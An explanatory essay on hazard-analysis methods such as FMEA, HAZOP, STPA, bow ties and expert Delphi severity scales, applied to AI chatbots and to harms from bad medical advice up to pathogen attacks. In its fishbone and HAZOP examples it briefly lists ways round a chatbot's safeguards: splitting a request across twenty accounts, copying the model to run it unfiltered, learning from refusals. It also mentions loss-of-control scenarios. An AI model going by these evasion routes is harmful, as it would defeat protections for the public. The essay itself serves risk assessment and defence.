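# Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, from Everyday Harms to Catastrophes

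## What hazard analysis is and what it is asked to do for AI

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts work out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Engineers have practised it for decades on missiles, nuclear reactors, aircraft and medical devices. Researchers and companies are now applying it to artificial intelligence, partly because regulators have begun to ask for something like it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a report that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the safety commitments from the Seoul AI summit all call on developers of the most advanced systems to assess large-scale risks, but mostly leave the method open. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no agreement on what those are.

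A general-purpose chatbot with many millions of users might today tell someone that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. A later version might help someone make a pathogen that kills thousands. These hypothetical cases look very different to an analyst because the bad medical advice hurts one person at a time and a company could count the injuries, while the attack has no track record. An analysis that handles both would at least need terms that fit both, and the ordinary terms of safety engineering mostly do.

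| Term | Meaning | Bad medical advice | Help with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people affected want to avoid | A user is injured or dies | Thousands of people die |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to a loss when outside conditions are unfavourable | The service presents a dangerous drug combination as safe | The service gives a user working instructions for a pathogen |
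| Harm | The damage actually done when a loss occurs | One patient's internal bleeding | The deaths and the disruption that follows |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | From a day's sickness to one death | Mass death |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is per stated unit | Injuries per million medical conversations | Successful attacks per year |
| Exposure | How many uses, people or systems are open to the hazard | Everyone who asks about medicines | Few capable attackers, very many possible victims |
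| Control | A measure that removes the hazard or reduces the risk | The service asks what else the user takes | A filter stops the instructions |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with the controls in place | Users who forget to mention a medicine | Attackers who get past the filter |

What a hazard analysis covers depends on what the analyst counts as a loss. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, limits harm to injury or damage to health, property or the environment. By that definition, a chatbot does no harm when it wrongly tells a family that they don't qualify for housing benefit. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) standard deals with unintentional death and injury, which on a plain reading leaves out a deliberate attack, even a catastrophic one.

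Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, avoid both gaps by letting an analysis target any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, including loss of reputation or of sensitive information. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the same idea to machine learning and counts discriminatory service and social polarization among the losses. Such a wide definition leads to disagreement about what counts as a loss. Everyone agrees that a plane crash does, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, observe that AI harms are contested and depend on context.

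Leveson and Thomas deliberately define "hazard" narrowly, reserving the word for states over which designers have some control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material, but not the wind that carries it towards a city. Similarly, a chatbot company has some control over what its service tells a user, but not over whether that user owns a laboratory.

Risk combines severity with likelihood. ISO/IEC includes exposure in likelihood, along with the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For AI, it helps to treat exposure separately because so many people use it. Even if only one medical conversation in ten million ends in an injury, a service that handles a hundred million such conversations a week injures about ten people every week.

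ISO/IEC also ranks controls. Designers should first try to make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for the user, since guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For the chatbot, this might mean training a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, then filtering its answers, then displaying a notice telling people to see a doctor. The Department of Defense advises against relying only on warnings, procedures and training where the result could be even one death, so by that standard the notice alone would be inadequate for both the medical case and the attack. Some risk always remains. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not *tolerable*, judged by the current values of society, so a chatbot could meet the definition and still injure people.

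### A hazard is not the same as a failure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, spent much of her career arguing that a system can cause harm even when nothing in it breaks. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did exactly that. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a trickle, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

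No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson gives the Mars Polar Lander as another example. Its legs generated false signals when they unfolded, and the software treated these as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

The chatbot can also cause harm when every part works as specified. Suppose a user asks which painkiller to take for a headache and does not mention a blood thinner. The model gives an answer that would be right for nearly everyone, the filter finds no forbidden topics, and the page displays its disclaimer. Nobody had specified that the service should ask about other medicines, so it doesn't, and the user bleeds. Conversely, an hour-long outage is a failure but usually hurts no one. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts Leveson's point that high reliability is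 neither necessary nor sufficient for safety as a first lesson for AI. In its example of predictive policing, developers may adjust a model until it passes tests for bias, but police discretion still leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed, and those arrests become data for the next model.

The attack shows this more clearly, because a chatbot that gives a would-be mass murderer good help is working well, and the better it works, the greater the hazard. Jackson and colleagues describe a recent adaptation of older methods in which assessors ask separately what hazards arise from a system's *incompetence* and from its *competence*. Bad medical advice belongs mostly under incompetence, and help with a pathogen under competence. An analyst who looks only for malfunctions will find some of the bad advice and probably miss the attack entirely.

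### From failed parts to lost control

The older methods mostly looked for malfunctions, for good reasons. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), safety engineering took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many of their losses came from avoidable flaws in the design of equipment and in the way people had to use it. One early method was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst takes each part or step in turn, lists the ways it can fail and traces the effects. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* credits the US military with developing it in the 1940s and documenting it in 1949. But Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree on both the year and the inventor, with some crediting the Ford Motor Company in 1977.

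Two kinds of diagram came next. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that would produce it. An *event tree* starts from one initiating event, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches forwards according to whether each safety system works or fails. Boeing, which used fault trees on the Minuteman nuclear missile, dated the technique to 1962 at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Ericson (1999) says H. Watson and A. Mearns began developing it there in 1961, for Minuteman's launch control system.

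Together, the two diagrams let analysts estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. The first large attempt was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the physicist Norman Rasmussen directed for the US nuclear regulator. About 50 commercial reactors of the relevant types were running in the United States, and none had released significant radioactivity in an accident, so the team had no such accidents to count. They split a meltdown into steps (coolant is lost, the emergency cooling does not start, the containment building gives way), estimated the probability of each, and combined them. They calculated that, with 100 reactors running, a given person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion per year. An early example of analyzing frequent harms and a catastrophe together, the study printed this figure in the same table as the risks from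 car crashes (one in 4,000), falls, drowning and lightning.

Thomas Wellock, the regulator's historian, describes the study's troubled start in a later NRC essay with nearly the same title, *The Reactor Safety Study*. Officials had wanted to persuade the public that reactors were safe, and the study's summary stated its tiny probabilities with more confidence than the thin data allowed. An outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The commission accepted the criticism and disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

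In this case, the list of ways to reach a meltdown proved more reliable than the estimated odds. One accident is limited evidence, but the episode is directly relevant to AI catastrophes, where the odds are also the weak part of the analysis. A company that assesses its own chatbot also has much the same reason to prefer a low estimate as the officials had.

Besides bad data, Leveson objected to the model of accidents underlying FMEA, fault trees and event trees. These methods treat an accident as a chain of events, so the natural remedy is to break a link with a stronger part or a backup. She thought this suited the electromechanical machines of the 1950s but not software, which seldom breaks and usually does what its authors told it to do. She considered the "Software Fails" box in many fault trees useless and misleading. She proposed treating safety as a problem of *control*, in which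 accidents happen when the people, organisations and machines that should keep a process within safe limits do not do so. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal did not contain hot gas, but also because engineers' warnings about the seal did not stop the launch. A later method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), turns this view into a procedure by examining how controllers direct a process and learn its state.

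### Where AI strains the older methods

The Reactor Safety Study is a useful comparison because its subject was fixed. Rasmussen's team studied two types of water-cooled reactor, with known parts and one dangerous outcome, the release of radioactivity from the fuel. A chatbot is harder to define because people use it for help with tax returns, grief, chemistry homework and code, and the company learns of many uses only afterwards. Jackson and colleagues regard this open-endedness as the basic obstacle, since classical probabilistic methods assume that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail.

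The decision logic of large models is also opaque. Filling in the lower branches of a fault tree requires knowing what would cause a wrong answer, and nobody fully knows that for a large language model. Errors may also go unnoticed, because a wrong dose can be stated as fluently as a right one. These difficulties vary a good deal between systems, so no single verdict covers all AI. An analyst can read the weights of a linear model, for example. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a linear regression that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators. They concluded that its main steps carry over but that different kinds of AI need different adjustments.

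An AI system's abilities can also change between versions. The 1975 estimates applied to the reactors expected to be running by about 1980, but a chatbot company may replace its model within months, and the new model may answer questions that the old one could not. An estimate of how much help an attacker would get can therefore be out of date before anyone has finished checking it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers a partial way to deal with the opacity of AI models. Hazards can arise from events in the system where a company deploys a model, and analysts can study that system (the filters, the staff who read the alerts, the rules on who gets access) without knowing how the model reaches its answers. The paper also argues that developers can't be highly confident they have found every significant risk unless they use a systematic method. That seems right,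 but a systematic method can still miss risks, and changes in a model's abilities remain a problem whichever method the analyst picks.

### Coverage and dilution

Discussions of AI risk often conflate two questions. The first, *coverage*, is whether hazard analysis methods can deal with both frequent harms and catastrophes. The second, *dilution*, is whether people who try to cover both will in practice neglect the catastrophes.

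There are early grounds for optimism about coverage. The table above describes both chatbot cases in the same terms fairly naturally, and Leveson and Thomas let the analyst include any mixture of losses and then rank them. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries with catastrophes in mind and say that they also work for other risks. They add that catastrophic risks may be intertwined with the rest, so studying them in isolation may not give the full picture. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless consider only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. They exclude job losses and algorithmic bias, though they grant that some of the same questions of method may arise there.

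Even if one method can cover both everyday and catastrophic harms, the everyday ones may still draw attention away from the catastrophic ones, because a method can include a loss that nobody has time to analyse. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and mainly used for severe losses such as deaths, so every everyday harm added to the analysis takes expert time. The chatbot company's analysts may have one row in their spreadsheet for drug combinations and one for pathogens, and spend the whole quarter on drug combinations because those complaints arrive every morning. Or someone may first notice an attacker in the logs they built to catch bad medical advice. Which happens depends on staff, budgets and deadlines, and the evidence has to come from organisations that have tried to address both kinds of harm.

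## Finding the hazards of a general-purpose system

A hazard analysis can cover both everyday harms and catastrophes only if someone first lists both. Engineers search for hazards in two directions. In a forward search, they start from a system's parts, steps or abilities and ask what could go wrong with each. In a backward search, they start from a loss and ask what could have produced it.

### Forwards from the parts, backwards from the loss

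FMEA is the best-known forward method. The analyst also notes the cause of each failure and the controls that might catch it, then scores the failure from 1 to 10 on each of severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, *Beyond the ML Model*, 2023). The analyst multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number*, so a failure that scores 8, 5 and 5 gets 200 and takes priority over one that gets 90.

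A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, makes the forward search more mechanical. The team takes each intended flow or action and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "part of", "reverse" and "late". For a coolant pipe, "no" gives a blocked pipe and "reverse" gives backflow. Koessler and Schuett cite an adaptation for AI from 2015, which dealt with computer vision. A team that tried five guide words on two functions of the hypothetical chatbot might get something like this:

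| Guide word | Answering a question about two medicines | Filtering out dangerous topics |
|---|---|---|
| No | Someone who has already taken both gets no answer | The filter stops running during an update |
| More | A long list of interactions buries the one that matters | The filter also blocks a parent whose child has swallowed poison |
| Part of | The answer covers the tablets but not the alcohol | The filter works in English but not in Swahili |
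| Reverse | The service calls a dangerous combination safe | An attacker learns from the refusals which topics matter |
| Late | The warning comes after the dose, when the user has stopped reading | Half the instructions reach the screen before the filter acts |

For a backward search, the same team could draw a *fishbone diagram*. They write the loss at the fish's head, add a bone for each category of cause (people, equipment, methods, management), and keep asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Suppose the loss is "thousands die in an attack the chatbot helped to plan". Under people, an employee might switch off the filter for a customer who seems trustworthy. Under methods, an attacker might spread the request over twenty accounts so no single conversation looks suspicious. Under equipment, a thief might copy the model and run it without the filter.

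The forward search would probably miss the theft, because the company's service keeps working normally afterwards. The backward search would miss the parent with the poisoned child, unless someone had already listed "a user in an emergency gets no help" as a loss. Both searches are limited by the list they start from, which is the list of functions for the forward search and the list of losses for the backward search.

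A *bow tie* combines the two directions. The team puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as "a user obtains working instructions for a pathogen". Causes go on the left, with the controls that should stop each one, and consequences go on the right, with the controls that would limit the damage. A chatbot company might find that it has three filters on the left and only the power to suspend an account on the right. Koessler and Schuett warn that bow ties ignore interactions between causes and often only record what people already know. Some also need to stay secret, since an attacker could use them as a guide.

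### What AGI companies were advised to use

Koessler and Schuett wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems at least as good as people at a wide range of mental tasks. They looked for methods suited to catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They found more than 100 techniques, starting from the international standard IEC 31010 and from practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They then dropped those that apply only to business risks, neglect improbable extremes, deal with mistakes in routine work, or were designed for hardware reliability.

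FMEA and HAZOP are not among the ten techniques that remained, and Koessler and Schuett thought fault trees and event trees too simple by themselves. They strongly recommended risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, in which experts make anonymous forecasts over several rounds. They recommended scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams, bow ties and causal maps less strongly. They only encouraged the use of STPA, checklists and *cross-impact analysis*, which examines how one event changes the probability of others. They considered STPA comprehensive but slow to learn and apply, so they advised companies to begin with bow ties and save STPA for complex problems.

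The advice rests mostly on experience in other industries. Koessler and Schuett say there is little evidence that the scenarios used in scenario analysis occur. They also seem to have applied their rule against neglecting extremes a little loosely, because they kept cross-impact analysis while warning that its simulations can overlook extreme outcomes. Their filter makes sense for catastrophes, but it removes FMEA, which is good at finding ordinary failures. A company that wants to cover both kinds of harm would probably have to add FMEA back.

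### Trials on machine-learning products

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* is based on interviews in the summer of 2022 with 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA in about five minutes using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using a new surgical technique, then asked how each might apply to a system the person knew.

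The interviewees strongly agreed that both methods would give useful structure to their work. They could easily name failures but doubted they could name them all. They noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, and they wondered how either method would work on a language model with no defined application. One product manager said the methods were very far from the company's engineering culture. These are first impressions from people without safety training, so they are better evidence of whether companies would accept the methods than of whether the methods find hazards.

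Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They first held workshops with 15 artists who used such models and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated them. They then carried out both analyses on each of three things: the preparation of training data, the combination of an image model with its filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished tool. One analysis took about 10 to 12 hours. FMEA yielded 47 failure modes in total, and STPA yielded 47 unsafe control actions (commands that lead to a hazard because someone gives, withholds or mistimes them).

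The researchers found through both FMEA and STPA that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words. Many of these words come from marginalised groups, so the tool might serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed. They used FMEA to find faults in the training data filters, and STPA also helped them find faults between teams. For example, the staff who set the ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to use. The researchers needed no detailed knowledge of the image model to find these problems.

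The researchers described the analyses as proofs of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings only against existing literature, so nobody knows how many hazards they missed. The STPA for training data began from six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. These are reasonable losses to consider for an art tool, but none involves deaths, so the analysis could hardly have identified a catastrophe. The study therefore supports using these methods on everyday harms but doesn't test them on catastrophes.

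### Searching by ability

A general-purpose model gives an FMEA few fixed steps to work through. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead index hazards by four kinds of *aspect*:

- *Capabilities* are the things a system can do, such as planning.
- *Domain knowledge* is its expertise in particular subjects, such as biology or computer security.
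- *Affordances* are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- *Impact domains* are where harm is felt, whether by individuals, society or the biosphere.

These four categories are divided into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. The individual hazards are only examples, and assessors must add those that fit their own system. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they aim for a good sample of the possibilities.

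The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this *bottleneck analysis*. More biological knowledge might take the chatbot from summarising textbooks to explaining why an experiment failed. Permission to order laboratory supplies would be a new affordance and would bring its own hazards even if the model's knowledge of biology stayed the same. The assessor then looks at pairs of aspects, because knowledge and access together might allow harms that neither allows alone.

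After that, the assessor traces paths forwards from the abilities and backwards from the harms. (Wisakanto and colleagues list the fishbone as a forward tool, but since it starts from the unwanted event, Koessler and Schuett's label of backward fits better.)

This index can include harms as different as one patient's bleeding and a pandemic. It gives up depth for this breadth, since Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also expect the largest harms to come from a system's competence, and they say these hazards are harder to assess than errors. Ordinary accuracy tests will therefore fill in the entries for errors much faster than the rest of the index.

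### What each source leaves out

Analysts can draw on published taxonomies, records of past incidents and scenarios of future disasters, but each source distorts the resulting list of hazards differently.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers existing lists of AI risks into a database at MIT, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One classification scheme records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release. The other sorts risks into seven domains, including misinformation, misuse and discrimination. The chatbot's drug error would fall under false or misleading information, and help with a pathogen under weapons and mass harm.

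Neither scheme includes severity or likelihood, so the two entries look equally important. The number of frameworks that mention a risk could be a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because it measures only how often authors have written about the risk. Risks from several AI systems interacting, for example, appear in only 7% of the frameworks.

Taxonomies can also help analysts think of new hazards. Koessler and Schuett describe a typology of global catastrophes that sorts them by the system affected, the way the damage spreads and the reason prevention fails. The typology mentioned AI only as a weapon, but by combining its categories differently they identified another possible hazard, in which food supplies collapse because people have handed them over entirely to AI systems they trust too much. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise suggest using the MIT repository for ideas when filling in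 their own index.

Incident records over-represent harms that happen often and that somebody notices. The interviewees in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said they had no rigorous way to identify risks after a launch unless users, the media or outside auditors reported them. A list based on the chatbot company's complaints would include many drug errors but no pandemics. It would include fewer cases of families wrongly discouraged from claiming benefits, because a family that believes it doesn't qualify has no reason to complain.

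Disaster scenarios have the opposite problem, because people who try to imagine a catastrophe often think of one they have already heard about. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the field for its repeated focus on commonly discussed risks and its attention to whatever is easy to measure. According to Koessler and Schuett, scenario analysis gives no guidance on which trends to combine, so the result depends heavily on who takes part, and there is no accepted criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Almost any set of scenarios will include an engineered pathogen, but it may leave out a fault that spreads through hundreds of hospitals because they all rely on the same model.

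Using all three sources would correct some of this, especially if the company records the source of each entry. It could then see, for instance, that every catastrophe on its list came from a few famous scenarios.

### Is the list possible without a defined use?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that general-purpose models have made risk assessment intractable because they have too many possible uses. Engineers of self-driving cars avoid this problem by stating an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car should work properly, such as a motorway in clear weather. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model. Assessors would consider the people involved, how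 harm could arise, the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that could miss cancers in people with darker skin because it had too little training data from them.

A chatbot company that followed this advice would analyse medical questions separately from questions about housing benefit. Its medical analysts would soon ask what other medicines the patient is taking, which a general accuracy test might never cover. The advice is persuasive for everyday harms because they depend so much on the setting. Khlaaf similarly complains that general lists of harms don't show how a harm would arise in a given system or how likely it is.

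The argument is weaker for catastrophes. An attacker has no reason to stay within the intended uses, and a model that can help with a pathogen can do so even if the company never meant it to answer biology questions. Khlaaf does count security threats as hazards and wants assessors to consider how a system might leave its safe limits. But someone has to set those limits, and a company may set them to suit itself. Wisakanto and colleagues raise this objection to *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. The people who write them may choose a setting narrower than the real one, and so leave out some risks.

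The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a company could search forwards within each defined use and separately search backwards from catastrophic losses for the model as a whole. The backward search would be manageable because the list of catastrophic losses is fairly short, even though a chatbot has practically endless uses. It would still miss any catastrophe that nobody had thought to list, and the forward search for everyday harms would remain incomplete because people would keep finding uses that the company had not defined.

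### Language models as assistants

Language models might reduce the time experts spend on this searching. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on a benchmark of 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry, all involving unintended drive force. The model receives the road layout, weather, speeds and nearby traffic. It has to describe the dangerous event, the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the risk. Another language model graded the written answers against those of experts, and on a sample of 180 its grades agreed closely with those of certified engineers.

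Given a few worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for the chain of causes behind the dangerous event was 0.20. Models often lost points because they left out important details of the scene. These low scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models generally do well at describing hazardous events.

The risk ratings were also weak, and they became more lenient when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first. The share of cases wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 15% to 41%. The test is weak evidence of whether models can find new hazards, though, because the researchers gave them the failure and its effect on the vehicle at the start.

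*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes a more open-ended trial from 2025, in which researchers used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With the model's help, they merged the hazards into 50. They said they would not otherwise have anticipated some of these, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.

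They did not compare the list with one from human analysts, so it is unclear how much the model added. They found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warned developers against leaving the judgement to the model. For the next stage, they chose three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. These were only meant to illustrate the method, but they left out the hazard of recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker.

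## Severity scales for unlike harms

Analysts use a severity scale to rank hazards by how bad the harm would be, so that they can decide which to work on first. Ranking harms of one kind is easy, since two deaths are worse than one. But the chatbot company's list includes a patient's internal bleeding, a family that wrongly gives up on housing benefit, and a pandemic, so the company also has to decide when harms of different kinds count as equal. If level 3 covers both ten deaths and a loss of $10 million, whoever wrote the scale has set an exchange rate between lives and money, perhaps without meaning to.

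Most severity scales are *ordinal*, which means that level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats severity this way, using MIT data on 1,498 AI incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories, such as physical injury, lost privacy and damage to democracy. These ratings don't establish whether an incident that destroyed a warehouse was worse than one that exposed a million people's medical records.

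### What makes a harm severe

A harm can be severe because it ruins someone's life, because it affects many people, because nobody can undo it, or because it falls on one group. Bad tax advice might waste an afternoon for each of a million users, while bad medical advice might kill one person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a grid by Nick Bostrom that plots the damage to each person, from imperceptible to crushing, against the number of people affected, from a single person to almost all future generations. The grid has no rule for deciding whether a mild harm to everyone is worse than a crushing harm to a few, so anyone who wants to rank them has to add such a rule.

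Grey and Segerie use reversibility to separate catastrophes from existential risks. Humanity eventually recovers from a catastrophe but never fully recovers from an existential risk. Reversibility matters for small harms too. A housing office can pay a family the money they missed, but that won't give them back the home they lost in the meantime.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, scoring each from 0 to 100 for severity and persistence. It uses economic impact as a proxy, which makes a cyberattack comparable with a pandemic but would probably understate the harm of a dictatorship that kept the economy running. The paper also mentions the alternative of giving each affected person a number between 0 and 1 for the damage to their health, but this too would miss most of what is wrong with the dictatorship.

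Totals also don't show how concentrated the harm is. If the chatbot wrongly discourages a thousand families from claiming benefits, it matters whether they are scattered across the country or all belong to one minority whose language the model handles badly. *AI Harmonics* (2025) offers an index that rises as more of the harm to stakeholders falls at the severe end of the scale. Political and economic harms scored 0.85, and financial and business harms scored 0.51. Analysts would still have to record who the victims are, because people who suffer severe harm may have nothing else in common.

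### How far "catastrophic" stretches

Under the US Department of Defense's safety standard, a single death is "catastrophic". *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts, set it at more than a million deaths. Grey and Segerie set it at about a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. Three of the four also give a threshold in money, from which we can calculate how many dollars each equates with one victim.

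| Source | "Catastrophic" begins at | Dollars per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | One death, or a loss of $10 million | $10 million |
| California Legislature | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | $20 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion lost | $100,000 |
| Grey and Segerie | About a tenth of humanity affected | No figure |

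The highest threshold is about 800 million times the lowest, although the thresholds count different things. Grey and Segerie count people affected, and their examples include mass unemployment as well as plague. Two people who agree that AI might cause a catastrophe could mean events as different in scale as a fatal car crash and the Black Death.

Anyone who ranks hazards with such a scale applies the exchange rate in the last column. The people who set the thresholds may never have calculated that rate, so it isn't their estimate of what a life is worth. Wisakanto and colleagues have a six-level scale that pairs one death with $10 million and 3.5 million deaths with $35 trillion, which is also $10 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths correspond to $10 trillion, a hundred times the figure Saeri and colleagues use. The rate also varies within the six levels. It drops to $1 million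 per death at the fourth (40,000 deaths or $40 billion) and to $800,000 at the sixth (500 million deaths or $400 trillion), where the reason may be that the world has only so much property to destroy.

A severity scale must also specify whether it counts harm per event or over a period of time. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the state's thresholds apply to a single incident. A chatbot that injures ten people a week would never reach them, because each conversation hurts only one person. But if one in ten of those injured people dies, the chatbot kills about 260 people in five years, more than five times California's threshold.

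### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues tried to put everyday AI harms and catastrophes on one scale. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository's taxonomy. To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The study ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Between rounds, participants could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. They rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

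The experts did not have to pick a single level of severity. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. The rubric defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
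| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

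The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
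| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 of a level for every risk. The chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics and 12% for dangerous capabilities. It stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

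These falls are hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations in one sentence, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. Risks that were initially rated higher also had more room to fall.

The experts separately chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, and power centralization came second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. The ranks may differ partly because every expert could choose it as a concern, while only the 111 who claimed knowledge of it could rate its severity. The rubric probably contributed too, because none of its ten columns covers one expert's fear that people would gradually and silently lose the habit of judging for themselves.

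### What the averages can bear

Two risks with the same mean severity can have very different tails. Suppose risk A has a 50% chance of level 3 and a 50% chance of level 4, and risk B has a 25% chance of each level from 2 to 5. Both have a mean of 3.5, but only B can reach level 5, a catastrophe, and it has a 25% chance of doing so.

Suppose that level 2 means no deaths, level 3 means 10, level 4 means 1,000 and level 5 means 2 million. The expected number of deaths is then 505 for A and about 500,000 for B. The mean obscures this difference because it treats the step from level 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although in this example the first adds nearly 2 million deaths and the second adds 10. The rubric also scores both a million deaths and human extinction as 5, so a reader can infer little about the very worst outcomes even from the chance of reaching that level.

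The study's results contain a milder version of this. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean to two decimal places, but their chances of catastrophe differ by about five percentage points. False information has a mean only 0.05 lower, but a little over half the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues publish the full distributions, so readers don't have to rely on the means.

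The top five may be so close because the scale is coarse. Each middle level covers a hundredfold range of money, and level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million. Experts who are unsure will spread their points widely, so their scores end up near the middle whatever the risk, and averaging over dozens of experts draws the means closer together. But the risks may also really be similar. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Both explanations could be true, and the means alone can't distinguish between them.

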